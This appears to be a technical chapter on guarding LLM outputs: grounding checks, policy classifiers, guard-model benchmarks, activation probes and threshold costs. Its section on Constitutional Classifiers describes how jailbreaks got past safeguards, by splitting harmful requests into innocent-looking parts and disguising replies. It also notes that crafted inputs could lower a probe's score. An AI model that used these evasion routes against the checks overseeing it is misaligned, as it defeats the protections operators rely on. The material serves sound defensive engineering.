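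A trained entailment model takes little compute to run. The one in HallDetect has 435 million parameters, needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory and generates no text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.663 on RAGTruth for MiniCheck, an entailment-based checker. MiniCheck was checking whole responses, however, and might have done better on single claims.

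A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. It is given the source and either the whole draft or one claim at a time, and it outputs whether the source supports the text. This needs no training data, and the judge can give reasons, but the quality depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Rathmayr and colleagues tested four small open models as judges and got between 0.42 and 0.73. They used a single untuned prompt, so these models could probably do better.

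Span-level detectors mark the words that lack support. LettuceDetect reads the source and the draft together and labels each token of the draft. Its larger version takes about 80 milliseconds. A reviewer can see where the problem is, but the detector doesn't show which passage, if any, contradicts the marked words.

Rathmayr and colleagues propose a probe on an observer model, which reads the source, the question and the finished draft but writes nothing. The observer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. The probe averages the activations from a middle layer over the draft's tokens and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability that the draft is unsupported. Earlier probes used the activations of the model that wrote the draft, which an operator cannot get from a commercial model behind an interface. With an observer, one probe can check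 drafts from any model. Each check takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, but the probe gives one score for the whole draft and doesn't identify which claim is unsupported.

The last design searches the source for the values in the draft and mostly ignores meaning. Răduță and colleagues, who work for the software vendor FlowX.AI, describe a claim form with a total of €1,234.56 that the model copies as €1,243.56. The wrong figure looks plausible, but a string search will not find it in the form. Their method also allows near matches and checks whether line items add up. A plain search would pass one of AWS's examples of an ungrounded answer, which gives the transaction charge on a credit card as 23.99%. That figure is in the bank's fee list, but it is the charge for late payment. FlowX.AI's full method would also look for the right label next to the number.

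| Design | AUROC on RAGTruth | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and near matching of values | 0.640 | Răduță and colleagues |
| Small open model as judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Entailment model on whole responses (MiniCheck) | 0.663 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Commercial model as judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.846 | Răduță and colleagues |
| Span-level detector (LettuceDetect, large) | 0.864 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
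| Probe on an observer (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.894 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Probe and span-level detector, averaged | 0.924 | Rathmayr and colleagues |

The detectors in the last three rows have an advantage because they were trained on RAGTruth's training set, where the labels reflect the same annotators' habits as in the test set. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on another dataset, AUROC was 0.84 or higher for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

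Training can help a judge at least as much as it helps a probe. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) built *SIRIN*, a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector on the same data, and trained the small open model Qwen3-4B as a judge on annotated examples. The trained judge reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on each of RAGTruth's three tasks. The best probes on the same model's activations reached 0.83 to 0.88, and GPT-5.4-mini with no training reached 0.82 to 0.89. An operator with thousands of annotated drafts should consider training a judge, but one with none will probably do best by prompting a strong commercial model.

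On text written from data records, exact matching gets about the same F1 as blocking every response. Răduță and colleagues report an F1 of 0.776 and conclude that the method is strong there, but about 64% of the responses contain an error, so a guard that blocked all of them would score an F1 of 2 × 0.643/1.643 = 0.78. The method's AUROC of 0.667 is a fairer summary. Exact matching may do better at the narrower job of catching miscopied figures, which this test didn't isolate.

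Two detectors are worth averaging only if both are good and they make different mistakes. Averaging the probe with LettuceDetect raised AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924, but averaging exact matching with Claude Haiku 4.5's scores lowered AUROC from 0.846 to 0.841. A builder who wants to use exact matching on amounts can let it block a draft on its own, with a threshold strict enough to keep false blocks rare.

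### Checking against rules

Some documents are easier to check as rules than as passages. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a Bedrock feature that converts a document such as a staff handbook into formal logic. One example rule is:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee of 18 months asks whether they can take parental leave, and the draft is "Yes, you are eligible." Several language models independently translate this exchange into values for the rule's variables: isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18, and the draft claims that eligibleForParentalLeave is true. Then a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements are consistent, tests the claim against the rules and returns VALID. If the draft had been "No", the solver would return INVALID. If the employee had not given their length of service, the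 claim could be true or false, and the solver would return SATISFIABLE, a sign that the draft leaves out a condition. When a draft contains several claims, the overall result is the worst one.

The solver's step is mathematically sound, so mistakes come from the rules or the translation. The example rule has a gap if it stands alone, because it grants leave to people who meet both conditions but does not deny it to anyone else. A draft telling an employee of six months that they are eligible would return SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. The builder would need to add a rule that nobody else qualifies.

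Translation errors are harder to rule out. If an employee writes "2 years", the models will reliably convert it to 24 months only if the variable's description specifies that conversion. Bedrock measures its confidence by how many of the translating models produce the same translation, but several models can make the same error. A VALID result also covers only what the models translated. AWS warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake.

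AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". That is a vendor's best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false blocks. A week later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledged that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. The feature also cannot block anything by itself. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it only returns findings, and the operator's application needs code to act on them.

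### Artificial errors and natural ones

A detector's score depends heavily on where the test errors came from. For the widely used test set HaluEval, researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares HaluEval with three sets of natural errors, which models made without being asked to. One of these sets is the paper's own TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers from three models and source texts of up to 94,000 characters. On HaluEval, every detector had an F1 above 0.8, and a model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.996. On the natural errors, no detector reached 0.7. The fine-tuned model fell to 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where a plain prompted judge scored slightly higher, at 0.694.

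For comparison, 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers contain an error, so a guard that blocked everything would score about 0.52. The detectors are useful, but an operator who chose one by its HaluEval score would expect far more than it can deliver. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. Newer models may do better, but being newer doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on RAGTruth's questions when Parchiev and colleagues tested it without training.

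Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the human labels. Chen and colleagues found that a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time and that two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so they collected up to six opinions on each answer. When other researchers re-annotated 408 responses from RAGTruth, the number of passages labeled unsupported rose from 86 to 865. A detector that correctly flagged the missed passages would have scored lower under the original labels.

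Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on those 408 responses and got an F1 of 0.776, with 84.5% precision and 71.8% recall. A commercial detector from Vectara raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the faulty responses. RT4CHART's judge was GPT-4o mini, and the same model reached an F1 of 0.727 when given the whole source and draft at once. Splitting the draft into claims therefore improved the verdict modestly, but it helped much more with finding the faulty words, where F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.40. RT4CHART scored 0.845 on a larger set that the team had relabelled, but a language model had picked which labels the team should review, and this may favour detectors that also rely on one.

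F1 is also likely to be lower than the published scores if an operator's model makes few mistakes. In RAGTruth, about 10% of the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contain errors. On these two models' responses, the F1 of Rathmayr and colleagues' probe fell from 0.763 to about 0.40 at its standard threshold, although the probe still ranked the responses fairly well.

### When the source is wrong or incomplete

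A perfect scorer would still pass errors that are in the source. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, which documents a similar check on the company's cloud, gives the example of a user who asks for the current interest rate. The draft gives 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The check flags the draft, and an optional feature rewrites it as "The interest rate is 4.5%," leaving out the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a correct answer with an outdated one. Microsoft advises operators to keep their sources accurate and up to date, especially in finance. The application can also discard passages past a certain age before they reach the model or the check.

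Retrieval can also miss a passage the user needs. Suppose the bank's search returns only the line about opening an account, and the draft reads "There is no fee for opening a checking account." The draft is grounded and relevant, but it doesn't mention the $10 monthly fee. Checking each claim cannot reveal the omission, because none of the claims is wrong.

One remedy is an answerability check, which runs before the model writes and tests whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions its passages can't answer, the trained judge from Parchiev and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.913 for GPT-5.4-mini. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are probably easier to recognise than the bank's, where the passage gives part of the answer.

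Parchiev and colleagues also put an answerability check and a grounding check around an assistant that answers from records of past conversations, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The share of correct answers among those users would have received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but the assistant now declined 35.9% of questions. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 13, and correct answers fell from 62 to 51. This may be a good trade for a bank, but the higher percentage alone doesn't show the drop in the number of correct answers.

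### Reasonable inferences and long texts

Some drafts go beyond the source in ways the operator would welcome. If a user asks what the checking account costs per year, "$120" follows from the $10 monthly fee but does not appear in the fee list. Bedrock's original grounding check, now called the Classic tier, lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. AWS added the newer Standard tier mainly to allow for these, and it suggests a threshold of 0.7 as a starting point for uses that involve them.

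The same draft can get different scores in the two tiers, so an operator who switches tiers has to retest the threshold. Classic is the default, and updating a guardrail's settings without specifying the tier switches the check back to Classic. An unrelated change to the settings could therefore cause the assistant to start blocking sensible answers.

Grounding checks can perform worse on long sources well before they reach their input limits. Bedrock accepts up to 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of response. The longest sources in TRIVIA+ would fit, but every detector Chen and colleagues tested did worse once the source passed 5,000 characters. The prompted judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest sources to 0.62 on the longest, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Sending only the passages the answer needs is therefore better than filling the available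 space.

The observer probe accepts at most 4,096 tokens and cuts any excess from the end, where the draft is. None of the RAGTruth test responses was long enough for this to matter, but with a longer source the probe could score a draft after processing only part of it. A builder can avoid this by counting the tokens first, checking each section of an over-long draft against the full set of passages, and blocking the whole draft if any section fails.

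## Classifying a draft against a policy

Suppose a 56-year-old customer asks a bank's assistant whether to choose Fund A or Fund B, and the bank's brochure describes Fund B as suitable for people over 50. The draft "Fund B suits you, since you are 56" might pass a grounding check, but it is personal investment advice, which the bank forbids. The bank needs a classifier to stop it.

### From a written policy to a classifier

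"Do not give investment advice" is too vague to train or test a classifier, so the builder has to write down what is allowed and what is forbidden. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls such a document a constitution. The constitution in its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allows recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. The bank's version might let the assistant explain what a fund is and quote its charges, but forbid it from telling a customer which fund to buy or when to sell.

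The builder then needs labelled examples, but a new assistant has no traffic to take them from. Anthropic had Claude write prompts and replies for every class of content in the constitution, translated them into other languages, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic also added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false blocks.

Examples close to the line between pass and block are the most useful. A classifier that sees only obvious cases may learn to block any mention of a fund. The bank could write pairs that differ by a few words, such as "Fund B has lower charges" (pass) and "Fund B has lower charges, so take that one" (block). For the Persona Guardrail test set, Pal and colleagues at Uber created hard cases easily by taking requests that were valid for one assistant, such as a travel agent, and giving them to another, such as a banking assistant. They also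 attached forbidden requests to valid ones. They used templates for attacks because the model that wrote their other examples refused to write them.

Once the builder has examples, they either train a model on them or write the policy into a model's prompt and use the examples as a test. Finally, the builder calibrates the result on ordinary traffic. If the bank will accept false blocks in 0.1% of conversations, it can score 10,000 ordinary ones and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries on Anthropic's own traffic, so a public collection only roughly predicts the refusal rate in deployment.

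A policy can list what the assistant must not do (a blocklist) or what it is there to do (an allowlist). Pal and colleagues compared the two on messages to and from four assistants:

| What the guard received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist, refined once | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
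| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A blocklist cannot cover every competent answer to a question the assistant should have declined. The team concludes that the allowlist is enough alone, but adding the blocklist cut the overall miss rate from 4.7% to 2.0%. A bank that fears a miss much more than a false block might therefore use both lists. The test also favours allowlists, because its labels follow the same allowlist that the guard received.

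An allowlist blocks legitimate requests that nobody thought to include. Uber has a model draft the list from the assistant's code, tools and prompts. The guard then runs in shadow mode, where it records verdicts on live traffic but blocks nothing, and the team adds the legitimate requests that the list left out.

### Four architectures at Uber

The simplest classifier is a fixed list of banned words or example messages. Pal and colleagues tried a list of example messages, along with three alternatives. They turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for the stored examples with the closest embeddings.

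| Architecture | How it decides | Performance | Works on new assistants | Effort to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Copies the label of the closest stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned model | Learns from labelled examples | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Embedding search for close matches, a language model for the rest | High | High | High |
| Language model | Reads the policy in its prompt | High | High | Low |

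These are the team's own ratings, and the paper gives no measurements to support them. They also reflect the needs of a company with many assistants that keep changing. Uber's fine-tuned model did well on assistants from its training data and worse on new ones, but that weakness would matter little to a bank with one assistant and stable rules.

Uber chose the language model, and picked Qwen3-30B-A3B, which favoured speed and approving legitimate requests over blocking more attacks. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, but let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A sister model let through only 7%, but it took 150 milliseconds and approved 96% to 99% of legitimate requests. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

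Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. To find errors, Uber uses a stronger model to judge live messages without access to the guard's verdict. People then settle the disagreements and review a sample of the agreements, since both models may make the same mistake. When an error leads to a change in the policy, the team tests the new version on other examples.

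### Open guard models

Several companies publish guard models, so an operator doesn't have to train one from scratch. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4, which reads text and images, as the latest in its series. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. IBM's Granite Guardian, now at version 4.1, checks text against a built-in criterion or one that the operator writes. *GraniteGuardian*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes how to make it answer at once or reason first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy it is given instead of a fixed set of categories.

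*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open guards on 5,000 exchanges. The replies came from two ordinary models and from versions of the same models with their refusals suppressed. Three large language models labelled 45% of the replies unsafe by majority vote.

| Guard | Parameters | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 0.861 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 0.842 |
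| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.836 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 0.815 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 0.814 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.660 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.629 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.579 |

A guard that blocked every reply would score 2 × 0.45/1.45 = 0.62. Llama Guard 4 scores only slightly higher because it passes too much unsafe text, and Google's ShieldGemma scores lower because it blocks too much safe text. Different definitions of "unsafe" may explain some of the gap between guards. One of the three labelling models also belongs to the Qwen family, which may help Qwen3Guard's score. Size made surprisingly little difference among the Qwen3Guard models.

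Even the best of these guards, YuFeng-XGuard, would make a poor veto at its default setting. On TRACE, it missed 10.6% of unsafe replies and blocked 14.8% of safe ones. At those rates, it would catch about 18 of the 20 unacceptable drafts among the bank's 1,000, but also block about 145 good ones. The bank would probably see fewer good drafts blocked, because TRACE's safe replies include refusals of dangerous requests, which are easier to mistake for harmful text than a list of fees. It would still have to calibrate the guard before using it.

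Setting a threshold requires a score, and many guards only write a word. *DARWIN* (2026), which uses Granite Guardian 4.1 and several other guards for comparison, describes how each guard's output becomes a verdict. For ShieldGemma, the code compares the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the builder can use 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33 as a score and choose any threshold. For most of the others, the code reads the label the guard wrote.

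Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", gives the operator a coarser choice between strict mode, which counts it as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts it as safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared the two modes. Strict mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 62.9 to 78.5 on one of seven test sets and lowered it from 89.3 to 82.2 on another. The better mode therefore depends on which test set the operator's own policy resembles.

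Auditors should be careful with a guard's explanations. When Wu and colleagues compared the evidence that guards cited with the passages that justified the label, the overlap on replies was only 13.7% for the best guard. gpt-oss-safeguard was the best at naming the category of a harmful prompt, with an F1 of 0.62. A log entry that gives "medical advice" as the reason for a block may therefore name the wrong rule, even when the block was right.

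### Guards that read the policy at run time

A fixed set of categories doesn't help a bank whose rule is "no personal investment advice". Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard accept such a rule as text, and the operator can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce, and a clear explanation matters more than speed. According to the news site TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks.

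*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models apply a policy they have just read. The guards were given 1,000 conversations and asked to list every rule that each conversation broke. At the easiest level, a policy had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest level rewrote the policy around invented concepts, so that guards could not rely on what they had learned in training.

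| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The percentages are the share of conversations in which the model's list was exactly right. Blocking a reply requires much less accuracy, because the conversations broke five to seven rules on average and a guard only had to detect one of them. The errors still matter, since a guard that misapplies an exception will block a reply the policy permits.

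Checking one rule at a time greatly improved gpt-oss-safeguard's results when rules had exceptions, partly because the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. GPT-5.5 also improved on rules with exceptions, from 35.3% to 51.5%, but got worse on independent rules, from 54.0% to 47.8%. GOV.UK Chat's single combined call is therefore reasonable for a strong model with simple rules, but risky for a small guard model whose rules depend on each other.

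Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords regardless of who was making a claim or whether it was being denied. At the bank, a classifier with this fault would block "I can't tell you to buy Fund B" because it contains "buy Fund B". The test examples should therefore include refusals and quotations of the customer's words.

### Why a reply needs its request

Suppose the bank's model answers the question about the two funds with "B, given your age." This draft doesn't mention money, so a classifier needs the question as well to recognise the answer as investment advice.

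Anthropic's 2025 system had this gap, since one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply alone. Both targeted help with weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a week-long public trial that February, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

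Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could break a harmful request into parts that each looked innocent, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who had also read the request. Such tricks tend to make the answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find tricks that reduced accuracy less.

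To fix this, the team replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in context as the model writes it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both the request and the reply. It used 50% more compute than the previous two classifiers because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

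Paid testers then tried to make both systems fail. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Both systems were calibrated to the same 0.1% on WildChat.

| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
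| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |

The failure rate fell by about half, but the new rate is based on only two failures. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The other evidence makes the improvement more believable. A later system, in which an exchange classifier that needed less compute screened traffic for a stronger one, had five failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate. Testers also took an average of 27 hours to find each attack that worked on all eight questions against the old system, but 100 hours to find the only such attack against the exchange classifier.

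Llama Guard, an open guard, can also judge the reply in the context of the prompt if the application supplies both, according to the *Llama Guard* page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. A builder who passes it only the draft is using it as an output-only classifier, perhaps without realising it.

### Reading the model's activations

The 2026 version of Anthropic's system adds a probe that scores the generating model's activations as it writes. Rathmayr and colleagues' grounding probe instead uses the activations of a second model, which is given the finished draft. Anthropic can skip running a second model because it runs Claude itself and the activations already exist.

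The calculation at each token is a weighted sum. If aₜ is the list of activations at token t, from every layer of the model, then

zₜ = w · aₜ + b  and  pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of zero means 50%.

One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so in training the probe averages the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen each score −3, the average is (8 − 45)/16 = −2.3, which doesn't trigger an alarm. In live use, a running average smooths the scores in the same way and requires storing only one number.

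The labels are a harder problem because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two replies might begin with the same explanation of how pensions work, and only one might go on to tell the customer to transfer their pension now. The shared opening would then appear once with the label "harmless" and once with the label "harmful", so ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the opening, even though that text is harmless.

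Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the training penalty towards the tokens that the probe already finds most suspicious. With z̄ₜ for the averaged score, the weight on token t is

weight = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens)

The penalty at each token is −ln pₜ if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is "harmless", with pₜ now computed from the averaged score. Here is how this works for a reply with just three scores:

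| Part of the reply | Averaged score | Weight | Penalty if labelled harmful | Penalty if labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −2 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| End | 3 | 0.992 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.07 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe should give low scores at the start and a high one at the end. A plain average would still penalise it heavily for the low scores, while the weighted total hardly does. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighting nearly triples the penalty compared with a plain average. This suits a check on a reply in progress, where one alarm stops everything that follows.

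The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. At the same 0.1% calibration, it let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the averaging or the weighting made it worse, as did reading fewer layers. The probe needs very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the team estimates that it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

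The probe also makes partly different mistakes from the separate classifiers, whose mistakes are more alike. Averaging its score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well. In the production system, the probe screens every exchange, and the classifier checks only the exchanges the probe flags.

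### Whether a probe is external

*PGuard* (2026) calls guards that take their signal from the protected model "native" and keeps "external" for separate models that read the text, so it would not count a probe as external. By the definition used here, a probe is an external control, because separate code computes the verdict and nothing the model writes can overrule it. For example, if the model ends its reply with "this answer is safe", the rule that blocks high scores stays the same.

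The probe is less independent than a separate classifier in another way, because its score depends on the model's activations, which the user's input shapes. An input that altered the activations in the right way could lower the score. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that this is much harder than tricking the model into a bad reply, and the test results are consistent with that view but don't prove it. The probe's weights also fit only one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain the probe, or at least retest it, whenever the model changes.

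Operators who rent a model through an interface can't build such a probe, so they would need an observer model like the one in Rathmayr and colleagues' grounding check.

### Judging the reply or the request

Input checks block some requests that the model would have handled safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) studies this problem in two models that accept images and text, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. Its guard, OutGuard, uses the model's activations to predict whether the reply will be harmful. Li and Zhan trained a classifier for each layer on labels that described the reply, so a refusal or warning in response to a dangerous request counted as safe. The classifiers for the best-performing layers then vote on the prediction.

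On its main test set, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of acceptable cases with LLaVA and 6.3% with Qwen, and missed 5.5% and 1.2% of harmful ones. Competing guards blocked between 11% and 100% of acceptable cases. One comparison suggests that most of OutGuard's advantage comes from its labels. A rival method, LoD, blocked 62.5% of acceptable cases with LLaVA. After Li and Zhan retrained it on OutGuard's data and labels, it blocked only 11.2%, but the share of harmful cases it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%.

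OutGuard's gains shrank on data from other sources, where its false-block rate rose to 21% and 26%. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it still blocked 58% and 63%. Those rates were lower than any competitor's, but too high for any operator to use it with customers who ask such questions.

The exchange classifier does better because it reads the request. This is consistent with these results if the guard uses the request to work out what the reply means and the label depends only on the reply. In the bank's training set, "Which fund should I buy?" would appear once with the draft "B, given your age" (block) and once with "I can't recommend one, but here is how they differ" (pass).

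### Errors by language, dialect and topic

A guard's average error rate can hide large differences between users. In most studies of language, guards do best in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 97.26 on English text, and every family of models did worse in African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) found the same gap in small classifiers, even after training them on both English and African-language examples. Wu and colleagues, however, tested 18 guards, and all except Llama Guard 4 scored higher on replies to Chinese prompts than on replies to English ones.

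Translating the training examples does not guarantee that a classifier will treat languages equally. It can learn to raise the score for non-Latin script alone, which makes harmless messages in Arabic or Hindi look suspicious. A builder who translates harmful examples should therefore translate harmless ones too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual data designed to remove this shortcut and reports false blocks and misses separately for each language.

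Dialect causes errors within a single language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text in African American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety checks for image generators with requests in five dialects, including Indian and Jamaican English, and found that the checks reacted to features of the dialect instead of the meaning. The errors included both false alarms and missed detections, since dialect grammar let some requests through.

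Differences between topics can be larger still. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. Even the English rate was low, probably because Google built ShieldGemma to detect sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, but not misinformation. Anthropic's probe had the opposite problem and flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

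Calibration on ordinary traffic won't reveal such gaps. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers write in a dialect that the guard handles badly. If the guard blocks 1% of acceptable drafts for these customers and 0.05% for everyone else, the overall rate is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%. The bank meets its target even though the false-block rate for one group is twenty times the rate for the rest. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 50 from that group, probably with no false blocks among them, so the bank needs a separate, larger sample for each group it wants to check.

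## Setting the threshold at which a draft is blocked

A target such as 0.1% false blocks determines the threshold, but the operator still has to decide whether that target is right. A lower threshold catches more bad drafts but also blocks more good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common bad drafts are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why accuracy depends on the share of bad drafts

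Suppose two guards each check a million drafts. The first is a classifier for a rule that the model almost never breaks, such as a ban on help with weapons. 100 of the drafts break the rule. The classifier catches 95% of these and blocks 0.1% of the good drafts. The second is a grounding check on a bank's assistant, and 50,000 of its drafts contain an unsupported claim. The check catches 70% of these and blocks 10% of the good drafts.

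| | Weapons classifier | Grounding check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct blocks | 95 | 35,000 |
| Misses | 5 | 15,000 |
| False blocks | about 1,000 | 95,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Bad share before the guard | 0.01% | 5% |
| Bad share of what users receive | 0.0005% | 1.7% |

Both guards have lower accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, than no guard. The weapons classifier makes about 1,005 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.90%, while an application that released everything would make 100, for 99.99%. Accuracy is 89% with the grounding check and 95% without it. This measure counts a miss and a false block as equally bad, and few operators would agree.

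Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, depends on the share of bad drafts (b) as well as on the guard's recall (r) and false-block rate (f):

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The weapons classifier is a much better detector than the grounding check. A bad draft is 950 times as likely as a good one to trigger it, compared with 7 times for the grounding check. But only 1 draft in 10,000 is one the classifier should block, compared with 1 in 20 for the grounding check, so more than nine out of ten of the classifier's blocks are mistakes. If 1% of drafts were bad, 91% of its blocks would be correct. On a test set like TRACE, where 45% of the replies are unsafe, 99.9% would be correct. An operator therefore can't assume that precision measured on a test set will hold on live traffic.

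A guard with low precision can still be useful. The weapons classifier stops 95 of the 100 bad drafts while blocking only 0.11% of all drafts. The grounding check has higher precision but blocks 13% of all drafts, and 15,000 unsupported answers still reach users.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a draft breaks the rule, C_miss the cost of releasing a draft that does, and C_block the cost of blocking one that doesn't. Releasing the draft has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

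p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If instead a false block costs the bank £2 in staff time and a miss costs it £198 on average in compensation and complaints, the threshold is £2 / (£2 + £198) = 1%. Among 100 drafts that each have a 1% chance of being bad, one is bad on average. Blocking them all costs 99 × £2 = £198 in false blocks, which is exactly what the bank saves by stopping the bad draft.

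A false block does less harm if the user can get a decent answer some other way, which justifies a lower threshold. Blocking prevents little harm if the user could easily find the same text elsewhere, so a miss matters less. The harm from each error also varies by subject, so the bank might set a lower threshold for investment advice than for questions about opening hours.

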